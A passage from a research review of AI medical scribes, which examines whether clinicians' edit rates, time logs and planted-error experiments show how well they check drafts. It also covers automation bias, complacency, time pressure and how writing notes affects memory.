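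Many of the edits made a correct statement more specific, as when "epilepsy" became "refractory focal epilepsy", so these percentages are not a count of corrected errors. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether the draft or the final version was right. They also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their results don't show how often clinicians sign a draft unchanged.

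Clinicians made most of their edits in the history and in the assessment and plan, where the doctor gives a diagnosis and says what happens next. They made fewer in the physical examination and the test results. Clinicians at Irvine could choose which sections to take from the scribe, and the sample included 149 histories but only 18 examinations, so there was much less examination text to edit. Scribes sometimes invent examinations, but the low number of edits there doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians neglected to check them.

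The same group's larger dataset suggests heavier editing than the UC Davis median. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 drafted sections with their final versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and inserted 165,939, or about three of each per section, and reworded 52,542. Part of the difference from UC Davis comes from the counting method, which treated a sentence as reworded only if the two versions were fairly similar, so a thoroughly rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one insertion.

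Zhou and colleagues started with 98,311 pairs and excluded about a third because the final section was empty or the clinician's specialty was missing. Some sections may have been empty because the clinician rejected the draft outright. If so, the edit counts leave out the drafts clinicians liked least.

Clinicians also add information that the scribe had no access to. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens, using the assessment and plan sections of 30,000 edited notes from several American institutions. All its authors have ties to Abridge, the scribe company. A language model looked for edits with no support in the information the scribe had received, such as a laboratory result the doctor had seen elsewhere, and flagged 57% of the notes. One author checked 20 notes by hand and found that 80% were true positives, which lowers the estimate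 to 45.6%.

The check covered only twenty notes, so the true figure could easily be a third or a half. The calculation also does not account for notes the model failed to flag. Even so, it suggests that clinicians often use the review to add what they saw, read or heard outside the recorded conversation. These additions may well be correct, but a hospital that counts them as scribe errors will overestimate how many errors its clinicians are catching.

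Developers can make a similar mistake when they train models on edits. Jeong and colleagues trained language models on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries and found that the models then wrote more unsupported content. The models had learned to add the kind of detail clinicians add, but without the information clinicians have. When the researchers removed the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste, the models kept much of the improvement and mostly stayed faithful to their sources.

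### Hedging words

Zhou and colleagues mainly studied hedging, the words doctors use to express uncertainty, such as "likely" or "possible". Hedging matters because a later doctor may treat a firm diagnosis as settled and stop looking for other causes. The researchers compiled a list of 536 terms and compared the original passages with the clinicians' reworded versions.

Clinicians added hedging to reworded text that had none in 4,803 sections and removed all hedging in 3,135. When Zhou and colleagues also considered whether each term expressed more or less certainty, 3,440 sections had become less certain and 2,516 more certain. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely", made 71 times. The researchers conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

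The counts do lean that way, but the reworded text also grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, and longer text usually contains more hedges. Dividing the researchers' counts by these lengths gives about 29 hedging terms per thousand words before editing and 30 after, almost no difference. The list of terms includes "if" and "or", which have many other uses, and it has 386 terms for uncertainty against 46 for certainty, so almost any added text will tend to score as less certain. The direction also varied by specialty. Dermatologists, for instance, moved towards uncertainty, while endocrinologists on average moved towards certainty.

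So the word counts are fairly weak evidence that clinicians make notes more cautious overall. Clinicians' own descriptions are better evidence that some of them do this deliberately.

### The reasons clinicians give

In January and February 2026, the Irvine group interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge in outpatient care, half of them in primary care. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the clinicians' reasons for editing into four groups. Twenty-six clinicians mentioned making the note more professional or quicker to read, 25 mentioned making it more complete or more precise for their specialty, and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. Only 17 mentioned protecting the record from inaccuracies.

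The interviewers showed participants examples of common edits and asked the reasons for them, so the counts partly reflect the examples and don't establish that accuracy comes last. A doctor who adds a missing symptom may also think of this as completing the note, although an auditor would call it correcting an omission.

Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One draft assigned a spouse's organ transplant to the patient. In another visit, a nurse came in to discuss a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the scribe put the discussion in the note. One clinician said the draft records a diagnosis as confirmed unless they state aloud that tests are meant to confirm it.

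Clinicians made other edits with insurers and lawyers in mind. A neurosurgeon described making sure the history gives the number of weeks of physical therapy, because an insurer may require that before approving an operation. Another clinician writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turns out differently. Clinicians also commonly edited for style. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* that drafts often use everyday phrasing. One interviewee preferred the medical term and wanted "black stool" to become "patient denies melena".

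A single edit can serve several of these purposes. Changing "due to diabetes" to "likely due to diabetes" makes the sentence more accurate and also better protects the doctor. A reader can't tell from the text which of these the doctor intended, or whether the doctor checked anything before making the change.

The interviewees were mostly frequent users, with more than 50 scribe-assisted visits each, and some were the hospital's informatics champions. So clinicians who gave up on the scribe because its notes needed too much correction are probably underrepresented.

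### Why the edit rate does not measure verification

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a note about a child's ear infection. The doctor compares it with what she remembers, looks up the child's weight to check the antibiotic dose, finds that everything is right and signs. A colleague receives an equally good draft and signs it as soon as it appears. Both notes have an edit rate of 0%, so the 143 unedited notes at UC Davis could be any mixture of checked and unchecked drafts.

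Suppose a 200-word draft says that a patient's left knee locks on the stairs, when it was the right knee. The doctor dislikes long paragraphs, so he cuts 40 words and replaces another 40 with abbreviations and shorter phrases. "Left knee locks" becomes "L knee locking". By the UC Davis vendor's formula, he has made 80 changes in a 160-word note, an edit rate of 50%, but the note still has the wrong knee. If he had only changed "left" to "right", the edit rate would have been 0.5%.

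Restyling can also change the meaning. In the content analysis by Guo and colleagues, one clinician replaced "a disintegrating disc" with "a bulging disc". The researchers classed this edit as putting conversational language into medical terms, but a bulging disc is a specific finding, so whether the edit was right depends on what the scan showed.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes to spot changes in physicians' vigilance. This seems reasonable if the figures are used only to prompt further investigation. If one doctor's share of unedited notes rises from 10% to 60% in a month, somebody should find out why, but the vendor may have released a better model. A minimum edit rate would be a bad target because clinicians could meet it by rephrasing.

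To measure what review achieves, researchers have to count errors before and after it. The narrative review *For the record* (2026) cites one such comparison, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The same reviewers might find fewer of a language model's errors, because those errors read more fluently.

### Whether editing declines with use

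Clinicians might edit less after several months if they come to trust a scribe, but none of the edit studies described here reports edit rates by month of use. The UC Davis pilot lasted only two months. Guo and colleagues studied drafts spanning almost a year but did not measure change over time, and they acknowledge that editing may shift as clinicians gain experience.

A decline in the edit rate would be difficult to interpret. Several clinicians whom Guo and colleagues interviewed had learned to speak with the scribe in mind, for example by recapping the plan aloud at the end of the visit. This could produce better drafts that need fewer edits, even if clinicians read as carefully as before. But the edit rate could also fall because clinicians have stopped reading the drafts. A hospital could distinguish these explanations only if it also tracked errors in the drafts. If errors stayed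 constant while edits fell, weaker review would be the more likely explanation.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians rely on scribes more over time. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a year after deployment at Inova, a health system in Virginia, 77% of active users in the emergency departments were using the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. During the original study period, the typical user had used it for 16% of notes. These figures measure only how often clinicians used the scribe, and a clinician who uses it for most notes may still review each one closely.

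### What time logs add and miss

Time spent in the note seems a better measure of review than the edit rate, because reading takes time even when it leads to no changes. If a doctor opens a 600-word draft and signs it two seconds later, that is good evidence that they didn't read it at that point. A long time in the note is much weaker evidence of review, since the doctor may have been restyling the text or talking to a nurse.

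Measured editing time also depends on how the software counts it. Kashiouris and colleagues measured "active editing time" in 14 emergency departments, from the clinician's first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft was ready until signature. They excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. This measure would miss the time a doctor spent reading the whole draft before clicking on it, or stopping for two minutes to think about a doubtful sentence.

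The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, because they considered this implausible. That makes sense for a note that a doctor typed, but with a scribe's draft, zero editing time may mean that the clinician signed without touching the text. The analysis may therefore have removed the clearest cases of passive signing.

By this measure, 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the scribe spent about the same time on each kind. The median was 19.2 minutes for scribe-assisted notes and 18.4 minutes for the others. The typical difference for the same clinician was 0.17 minutes (95% confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more). Yet clinicians typed 722 fewer characters in each scribe-assisted note.

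Reading and correcting the draft may have taken up the time that clinicians saved on typing. But the measure left out the time doctors spend dictating or typing the original text of a conventional note, so it may have missed a saving there. The scribe also drafted only three sections of the emergency note, and clinicians had to complete the rest, including their medical decision-making, so much of the 19 minutes may have had nothing to do with the draft. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. The review adds that measures of the editing burden are uncommon.

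Logs could also record whether the clinician opened the transcript, which would help show whether they checked the draft. Someone who opens it at the sentence about a drug dose is probably checking the dose. But another clinician might open it only to copy a phrase, and a doctor who checks the draft from memory has no need to open it. None of the studies described here reports how often clinicians open the transcript.

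The delay before signing is easier to obtain. Kashiouris and colleagues found that clinicians finished scribe-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those who went home. Earlier signing gets the note to the next doctor sooner and gives the reviewer less time to forget the visit, but it could also mean that clinicians signed more hastily. After the main rollout, clinicians finished the average scribe-assisted note about 21 hours after the decision to admit or discharge the patient, compared with 25 hours for other notes. That average suggests that some clinicians review drafts long after the patient has left, although a few very late notes could account for much of it.

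### How much time scribes save

Randomised trials give the best evidence on time, because clinicians who choose to use a scribe may differ from those who don't. In a trial covering 72,369 encounters, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two commercial scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* (Haimovich and Fazel, 2026), a narrative review, reports that physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time in notes than the control group, while those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no statistically significant reduction. Physicians also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies.

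In a second trial, Afshar and colleagues introduced a scribe to 66 practitioners in stages over 24 weeks. Their time on notes fell by about 22 minutes a day (95% confidence interval 10 to 33 minutes).

Rotenstein and colleagues followed a much larger group, 8,581 clinicians at five American academic institutions, and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who adopted a scribe and those who did not. According to Haimovich and Fazel, adoption was associated with 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation and 13.4 fewer total minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. Time in the record outside scheduled work did not change significantly. Most sites let clinicians decide whether to adopt a scribe, so some of the difference may come from who chose to use one.

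These savings are real but modest. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours would save about 48 seconds per visit, or 16 minutes over the day. In the census of scribe errors described earlier, the slowest check, for a missing diagnosis, took nearly 14 minutes, which would use up most of that saving. If clinicians currently check very little, thorough review could easily take more time than the scribe saves.

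None of these results shows how much clinicians check, because the trials report only the total time in a note, which includes composing, reading and correcting text. Suppose a doctor spends six minutes on a note without a scribe, five typing and one rereading. With a scribe, the total falls by 10% to 5.4 minutes. The doctor might now spend two minutes typing and 3.4 minutes checking the draft, or five minutes restyling it and 24 seconds reading it for sense. The logged time would be the same whether checking had increased or decreased.

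The larger time saving with Nabla is ambiguous for the same reason. Its drafts may have needed less correction than DAX Copilot's, or physicians may have read them less closely. A hospital that compared the two products only on time saved could choose the one whose errors its doctors were less likely to notice.

Haimovich and Fazel advise against automatically turning the saved time into extra appointments before anyone knows the effect on workload and safety. In Rotenstein and colleagues' study, adoption was already associated with a small increase of about one visit every two weeks. A hospital that wants to add more would need to know whether clinicians are saving time on typing or on checking. Screen recordings could help separate the two, and test drafts with planted errors would show how many errors clinicians catch in the time they spend.

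## Why errors pass review

An error in a draft can reach the signed note either because the clinician never checks the passage that contains it or because they check it and don't notice the error. Extra time between patients might help with the first problem, but it won't help much when a doctor reads a wrong dose carefully and believes it.

### Checking and noticing

The detection rate is the share of errors in drafts that the clinician finds and corrects before signing. It is the product of two probabilities:

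detection rate = chance of checking × chance of noticing

The chance of checking is the chance that the clinician reads the relevant passage intending to check it. The chance of noticing is the chance that a clinician who is checking recognises the error. An omission has no passage of its own, so the clinician checks for one by asking whether that part of the note is complete. Passive signing lowers the chance of checking, while plausible wording, omissions and faded memory lower the chance of noticing.

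Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients a week and 5.3% of the drafts, the share in the UC Davis pilot, contain one serious error each. Suppose also, using probabilities invented for illustration, that the doctor checks the relevant passage 70% of the time and notices 60% of the errors in the passages checked. The doctor then catches 42% of the errors (0.7 × 0.6) and signs notes containing the other 58%, about 3.1 errors a week.

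| Illustrative case | Chance of checking | Chance of noticing | Serious errors signed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| The doctor checks every passage | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| The doctor notices more errors | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The chance of catching an error is the chance that the doctor checks multiplied by the chance that they notice the error, so improving one catches more errors when the other is high. Even a doctor who always checks will leave about two faulty notes a week if they still overlook 40% of the errors in front of them. Improving both checking and noticing reduces this to about one a fortnight.

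The 5.3% figure is probably too low because Taylor and colleagues counted only the errors that the physicians noticed. If the physicians noticed 60% of the serious errors, the true share would be 8.8%, and the doctor at the starting point would sign about 5.1 faulty notes a week.

In practice, how often doctors try to check a note and how often they succeed affect each other. People defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education. A doctor who would have to search a long transcript to confirm one sentence may decide not to try. Deleting the transcript could therefore reduce both.

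There is no reliable estimate of either probability for AI scribes. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a set of review skills for trainee doctors, notes that human review protects the record only if the reviewer is competent and the review takes place. It concludes that the published evidence addresses neither condition, because studies of deployed scribes have focused on time and burden.

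### Planted errors in message drafts

Researchers can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many of them clinicians correct. No published experiment appears to have done this with ambient-scribe notes or AI-written discharge summaries. The closest is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which doctors answered patients' messages (this is separate from their scribe study).

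Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a study of 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, and four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

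PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of them missed each error. Only five caught the missed ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Some may have been improving the tone. This is direct evidence that a clinician can edit an AI draft without verifying it. Edit rates from real clinics provided only indirect evidence of this.

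A close reader can usually spot the misspelled drug name without knowing the patient, so the misses suggest that many physicians weren't reading closely, although some may have seen the typo and thought it harmless. The ketoacidosis draft is harder to interpret, because a physician may have skimmed it, or read it carefully and found a stomach virus a convincing explanation.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply that contained an error.

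These results may exaggerate the problem in ordinary practice. The patients were fictitious, so mistakes could not harm anyone. All the physicians worked from drafts, so some might have given the same outdated vaccine advice without one. Clinicians at work also discard most message drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from system logs that 75 professionals at a large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise reports that use was low in pilots and that almost all drafts needed editing before clinicians could send them.

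Doctors can discard a drafted reply to a patient much more easily than a scribe's draft note. They can type a two-line reply in less time than it takes to fix a bad one, but if they reject the scribe's draft, they have to write the whole note from memory. Scribe users therefore have more reason to keep a mediocre draft and repair it.

Reviewing a scribe's note also takes different knowledge, because the doctor has to recall what happened in the visit, while physicians answering the simulated messages needed medical knowledge and had the patient's description on the screen. Memory should help the doctor catch a wrong follow-up date soon after the visit, but it helps less with the twelfth patient of the day or with a detail that seemed minor at the time. The one-third detection rate shows that review can miss errors, but it would be a poor estimate of the rate for scribe notes.

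### Automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Parasuraman and Manzey later brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both automation bias and the related problem of complacency by how people allocate attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling. A doctor reviewing a finished-looking note while patients wait is in much the same position, though the pilots and operators in those studies weren't checking written text.

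In medicine, the clearest measurements of how wrong AI suggestions affect reviewers come from image reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

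Even expert radiologists with the mammogram in front of them often followed bad advice from the software. The effect on scribe notes is probably weaker for facts that the doctor remembers well. Rating a mammogram is a judgement, and a radiologist who hesitates between two categories has some reason to let the software decide, but a doctor who clearly remembers saying "three months" has no such reason to accept "two weeks". The effect could be just as strong where the doctor is unsure, for example about which of two similar drugs a patient said she had tried.

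Automation bias is difficult to train away because good AI advice does help people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI support made an accurate decision much more likely and incorrect support reduced accuracy below the level without AI. Someone who relies on software that is usually right will do well on most cases, so experience gives them little reason to stop relying on it.

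### Complacency after many good drafts

In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, a commentary for doctors, Bala (2026) discusses the Australian Commission's warning about automation bias among scribe users. Bala, who analyses billing operations for an outsourcing company, argues that doctors would stay alert if a scribe were wrong half the time, but are tempted to stop checking one that is right 95% of the time.

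Biro and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. They think physicians' attention may have declined during the task because most of the 18 drafts were sound. Their experiment didn't test this, since it had no comparison group that received mostly bad drafts. The mammography experiment didn't test it either, because every reader began with ten correct suggestions.

An anecdote supports Bala's view. Boyer, the Kaiser psychotherapist who told HealthDay that his scribe was "not super useful", does correct its notes, and complains about how much work it is. Bala's own evidence is weaker. He takes the 15% of UC Davis notes that physicians signed without edits as a sign that they had relaxed, but they may have checked those notes without changing them.

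If complacency works as Bala describes, a more accurate scribe could in theory lead to a worse record. In the illustrative figures, the doctor initially signs 58% of the serious errors. If an update removed more than 42% of the serious errors from the drafts, fewer would reach the record even if the doctor stopped checking altogether. But if serious errors fell by only a tenth and the doctor responded by checking 40% of passages instead of 70%, the number signed would rise from 3.1 a week to about 3.6. If the update mostly removed the absurd errors, the remaining ones would also be harder to notice.

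### Time pressure

Time pressure probably reduces checking, because reading is the easiest part of the job to shorten without anyone noticing. *From authoring to editing* cites an argument by Ohde and colleagues that people choose whatever takes the least effort, so organisations underestimate how demanding it is to review AI text. Direct evidence on time pressure is scarce, and the best available comes from pathology.

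In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's incorrect one. Under time pressure, this happened about as often, but the estimates became less accurate. The researchers had to discard part of their data and relied on descriptive statistics, so the result is only suggestive.

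These experts had to make every assessment, however little time they had, but a doctor in a clinic can respond to time pressure by not reading the draft at all. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well people judge AI output under pressure than of whether they look at it.

### Why careful readers miss errors

Some experiments ask doctors only to look for errors. Doctors in these experiments almost always check, so the results mainly measure whether they notice the errors. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test, which used real notes from three Seattle hospital systems and texts based on medical exam questions. Annotators planted a single error in about half of them: a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step in care or infectious organism. Two doctors then read 569 of the notes, said whether each contained an error and, if so, identified the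 sentence.

One doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. In the notes with errors, they identified the sentence containing the error between 60% and 76% of the time for most types of error. One of them found only 29% of the errors in which a note named the wrong infectious organism, although few notes had this type of error.

Annotators of the hospital notes had to choose errors that contradicted at least two other parts of the note, so a reader could in principle find them all from the text. One doctor was right about whether a note contained an error in 76% of cases, but got the location right as well in only 42%. The other doctor's figures were 77% and 71%. Two doctors are too few to establish a typical rate, but their results show that a qualified reader who is looking for an error can still miss many. The task is also hard for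 software. Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, raised the accuracy of GPT-5, a 2025 language model, to 78.5% by refining its instructions, about level with the better doctor.

People wrote the errors in MEDEC, and neither doctor had met the patients, so the test measures medical knowledge and attention to consistency. Many scribe errors don't contradict anything else in the note. The halved paracetamol dose described earlier would go unnoticed in any test of this kind, because only someone who knew what the patient's doctor had prescribed could tell that it was wrong.

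People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, both in laboratory search tasks and in screening work such as baggage inspection. Serious errors by AI scribes are rare too. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from experimental note-writing systems. They classed 1.47% of the sentences as fabrications and 44% of those as significant, which is about one significant fabrication in every 155 sentences.

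Errors were far more common in the experiments than in the UC Davis pilot. Half of the MEDEC notes and four of the 18 message drafts contained one, compared with about one in 19 drafts in the pilot. If rare errors in clinical notes are easier to miss, as rare targets are in luggage screening, doctors at work would notice a smaller share of errors than doctors in these tests. This seems likely, but reading a note about one's own patient isn't much like scanning luggage, and none of the experiments on clinical text varied how often errors appeared.

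**Fluent text.** Clinicians like to describe the ridiculous scribe errors, which they can catch without remembering the visit. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a scribe used by cardiologists in Dutch turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". The cardiologists also caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which the scribe had added after a patient described their cancer history. That advice would seem strange coming from a cardiologist, but it would look normal in an oncologist's note, where the reviewer would have to remember the visit to catch the error.

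Confident, well-written prose may also make readers less suspicious in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A fairly simple test would give reviewers polished and clumsy versions of a note containing the same errors. Without such a test, it is unclear how much the polish itself makes a plausible error harder to catch.

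**Omissions and memory.** A doctor who reviews a note from memory can catch an omission only by recalling the missing fact unprompted. That becomes less likely as the hours pass, and may be even less likely for doctors who no longer write the notes themselves.

### Clinicians who catch errors

Other experiments give a more favourable picture of review. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans, starting some reports from a standard template for a normal scan and others from a GPT-4 draft. The researchers had planted one to three errors in half of the drafts, such as a false finding or the omission of a real one. An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors.

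The reports written from AI drafts averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors each, against 0.38 for those written from the template, a difference that could easily be chance. That makes about eight significant errors across 30 AI-assisted reports, even though about half of the drafts had at least one planted error. The readers may well have removed most of the planted errors, although not all of these would have counted as clinically significant. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the AI drafts.

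The experiment had only three readers, so it could have missed a real increase in errors, and four of the seven authors work for a radiology AI company. These readers might do better than the physicians who answered messages because radiologists have to look at the scan and can compare the draft with it, while the physicians could finish their task by reading the draft alone. Reviewing a scribe's note is more like answering those messages, unless the doctor goes back to the transcript or tries to recall the visit.

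Dedicated checkers also perform fairly well. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists logged errors in radiology reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. They logged almost none in reports with no planted errors, an average of 1.3 in reports with one or two, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. These averages follow the true numbers quite closely, though they don't show that the logged errors were always the planted ones. The radiologists had no other task, whereas a clinician reviews a draft at the end of a visit with the next patient waiting.

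Some results look better than they are because of the denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after AI advice in only 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%) and gained it in 477 (9.1%), but the total includes all the readings in which the AI was right and could do no harm. The mammography experiment, by contrast, reports accuracy only for cases in which the suggestion was wrong. Across all 40 mammograms, its losses would be about 18% of readings for inexperienced radiologists and 11% for very experienced ones, which is still far more than 0.6%, but the gap is smaller than the original figures suggest.

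AI assistance can also reduce errors in finished work, even when the AI makes some of its own. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, using the patients' stored test results. For each patient, one cardiologist worked with AMIE, an experimental system from Google, and another worked alone. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones.

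The cardiologists reported a likely significant fabrication by AMIE in 6.5% of cases, and some caught one by questioning the system. In one case, AMIE had invented an abnormality of the heart muscle and withdrew the claim when challenged. This shows that clinicians can catch invented findings when they have the source data and a reason to engage with it. However, the 6.5% includes only the fabrications they noticed, and the trial tested advice on diagnosis and management rather than documentation.

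Doctors don't always defer to AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. The physicians evidently didn't use some of its good advice. Automation bias therefore depends on the task and the tool, and a rate measured in one setting shouldn't be applied to another.

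*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports the most relevant evidence that scribe users notice errors. In a survey from its outpatient trial, 47% of staff who responded had noticed fabrications, including invented allergies, weights and smoking histories. Many clinicians therefore read their drafts well enough to find invented facts. The survey can't show what share of the fabrications they found, because staff couldn't report errors they had overlooked.

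### Why warnings may change little

Warning clinicians that scribes make mistakes and asking them to read carefully may not be enough. In a randomised trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had already completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group exposed to errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

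All 44 had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. But 20 hours of instruction, far more than most clinics could offer with a new scribe, still left these physicians vulnerable. AI explanations are not a dependable remedy either. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites, systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

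Another weakness of a general warning is that it mainly affects how likely the doctor is to check a passage. In the worked example, even if a warning made the doctor check every passage indefinitely, there would still be 2.1 faulty notes a week, because being told to take care doesn't help the doctor recall a forgotten remark.

The effort is also large compared with the visible reward. In that example, moving from 70% to 100% checking catches about one more serious error a week. If the extra reading took one minute per note, the doctor would spend 100 minutes to find that error. This may be an excellent use of time from the patient's point of view, but a doctor without protected time will experience it as an hour and a half of reading correct notes, and will probably soon go back to the old habit.

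Finally, doctors rarely learn about the errors they miss. A faulty note that passes review looks the same to its signer as a correct one, so each miss adds to the doctor's confidence in the scribe. In the message simulation, for example, most physicians thought the drafts were safe because, as far as they could tell, nothing had gone wrong.

More specific advice may work better. Bala recommends checking medications and diagnoses first, which directs doctors' limited attention to passages where errors can do serious harm. However, doctors may then read the rest of the note less closely.

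Warnings about a particular patient can change what clinicians do, at least under good conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that showed clinicians at Penda, a primary care provider in Kenya, a red alert when it detected a likely serious problem in a visit. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in a comparison group whose clinicians didn't see the alerts. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began actively supporting its use, the share fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. Because the two changes came together, their separate effects are unknown, but showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference at first.

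## Memory and engagement when clinicians stop writing notes

A doctor who checks a draft from memory can find only the errors that conflict with what she remembers. Writing the note herself may help her remember the visit. If so, she may become worse at checking notes once she stops writing them.

The evidence that clinicians remember less when they stop writing notes is thin, and comes mainly from interviews with doctors and laboratory experiments with word lists. There is also evidence against it. Doctors who use scribes report paying more attention to their patients, which may well help them remember more.

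### What writing a note does for the writer

To write a note, a doctor has to decide which of the things a patient said matter, put them in order and commit to a view of what is wrong. In *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* (Jalilian, Manafi and colleagues, 2026), one senior physician called writing notes painful but said it "helps me to crystallize my thinking". Another sometimes remembers a point from the discussion while rereading a note, or after signing it, and goes back to add it.

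A doctor who writes during the visit can also notice what she has not asked. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed a family physician who knows the standard questions for a fever and a runny nose. While typing, this physician sometimes sees that the note looks too short and works out which questions are missing. A doctor who uses a scribe usually has no half-written note to look at, so she may not notice the gap until the patient has gone home. Comparing the draft with the recording wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the question would be missing from both.

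Doctors also use the note to record judgements that they don't want to say aloud. One of the Toronto physicians told a patient that her lump needed investigation, and later wrote privately that the mass was large, fixed to the chest and concerning. An AI scribe can't draft that sentence from the conversation, so the doctor still has to do some of the thinking.

But not every conventional note involves this much thought. An intensive care physician told Jalilian and colleagues that templates and stored phrases let doctors finish some notes in minutes. Duggan, Gervase and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, found that clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania typed only 11.2% of the characters in their notes even before they had a scribe. The rest included dictation, which the doctor still has to compose, and copied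 text, which the doctor doesn't, but the figure doesn't separate the two. A scribe therefore removes much more mental work for some doctors than for others.

### The generation effect

People tend to remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. *The Generation Effect* (Slamecka and Graf, 1978) demonstrated it in five experiments with students.

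In the first experiment, 24 students worked through 100 pairs of words on cards. Some students read both words, such as "rapid" and "fast". Others saw "rapid" and the letter "f", knew that the answer was a synonym, and had to produce "fast". All said both words aloud. The rule and first letter made the answers predictable, so both groups ended up with the same words and neither could gain an advantage by choosing memorable ones. On a recognition test immediately afterwards, the students who had produced the words recognised more of them and were more confident about them.

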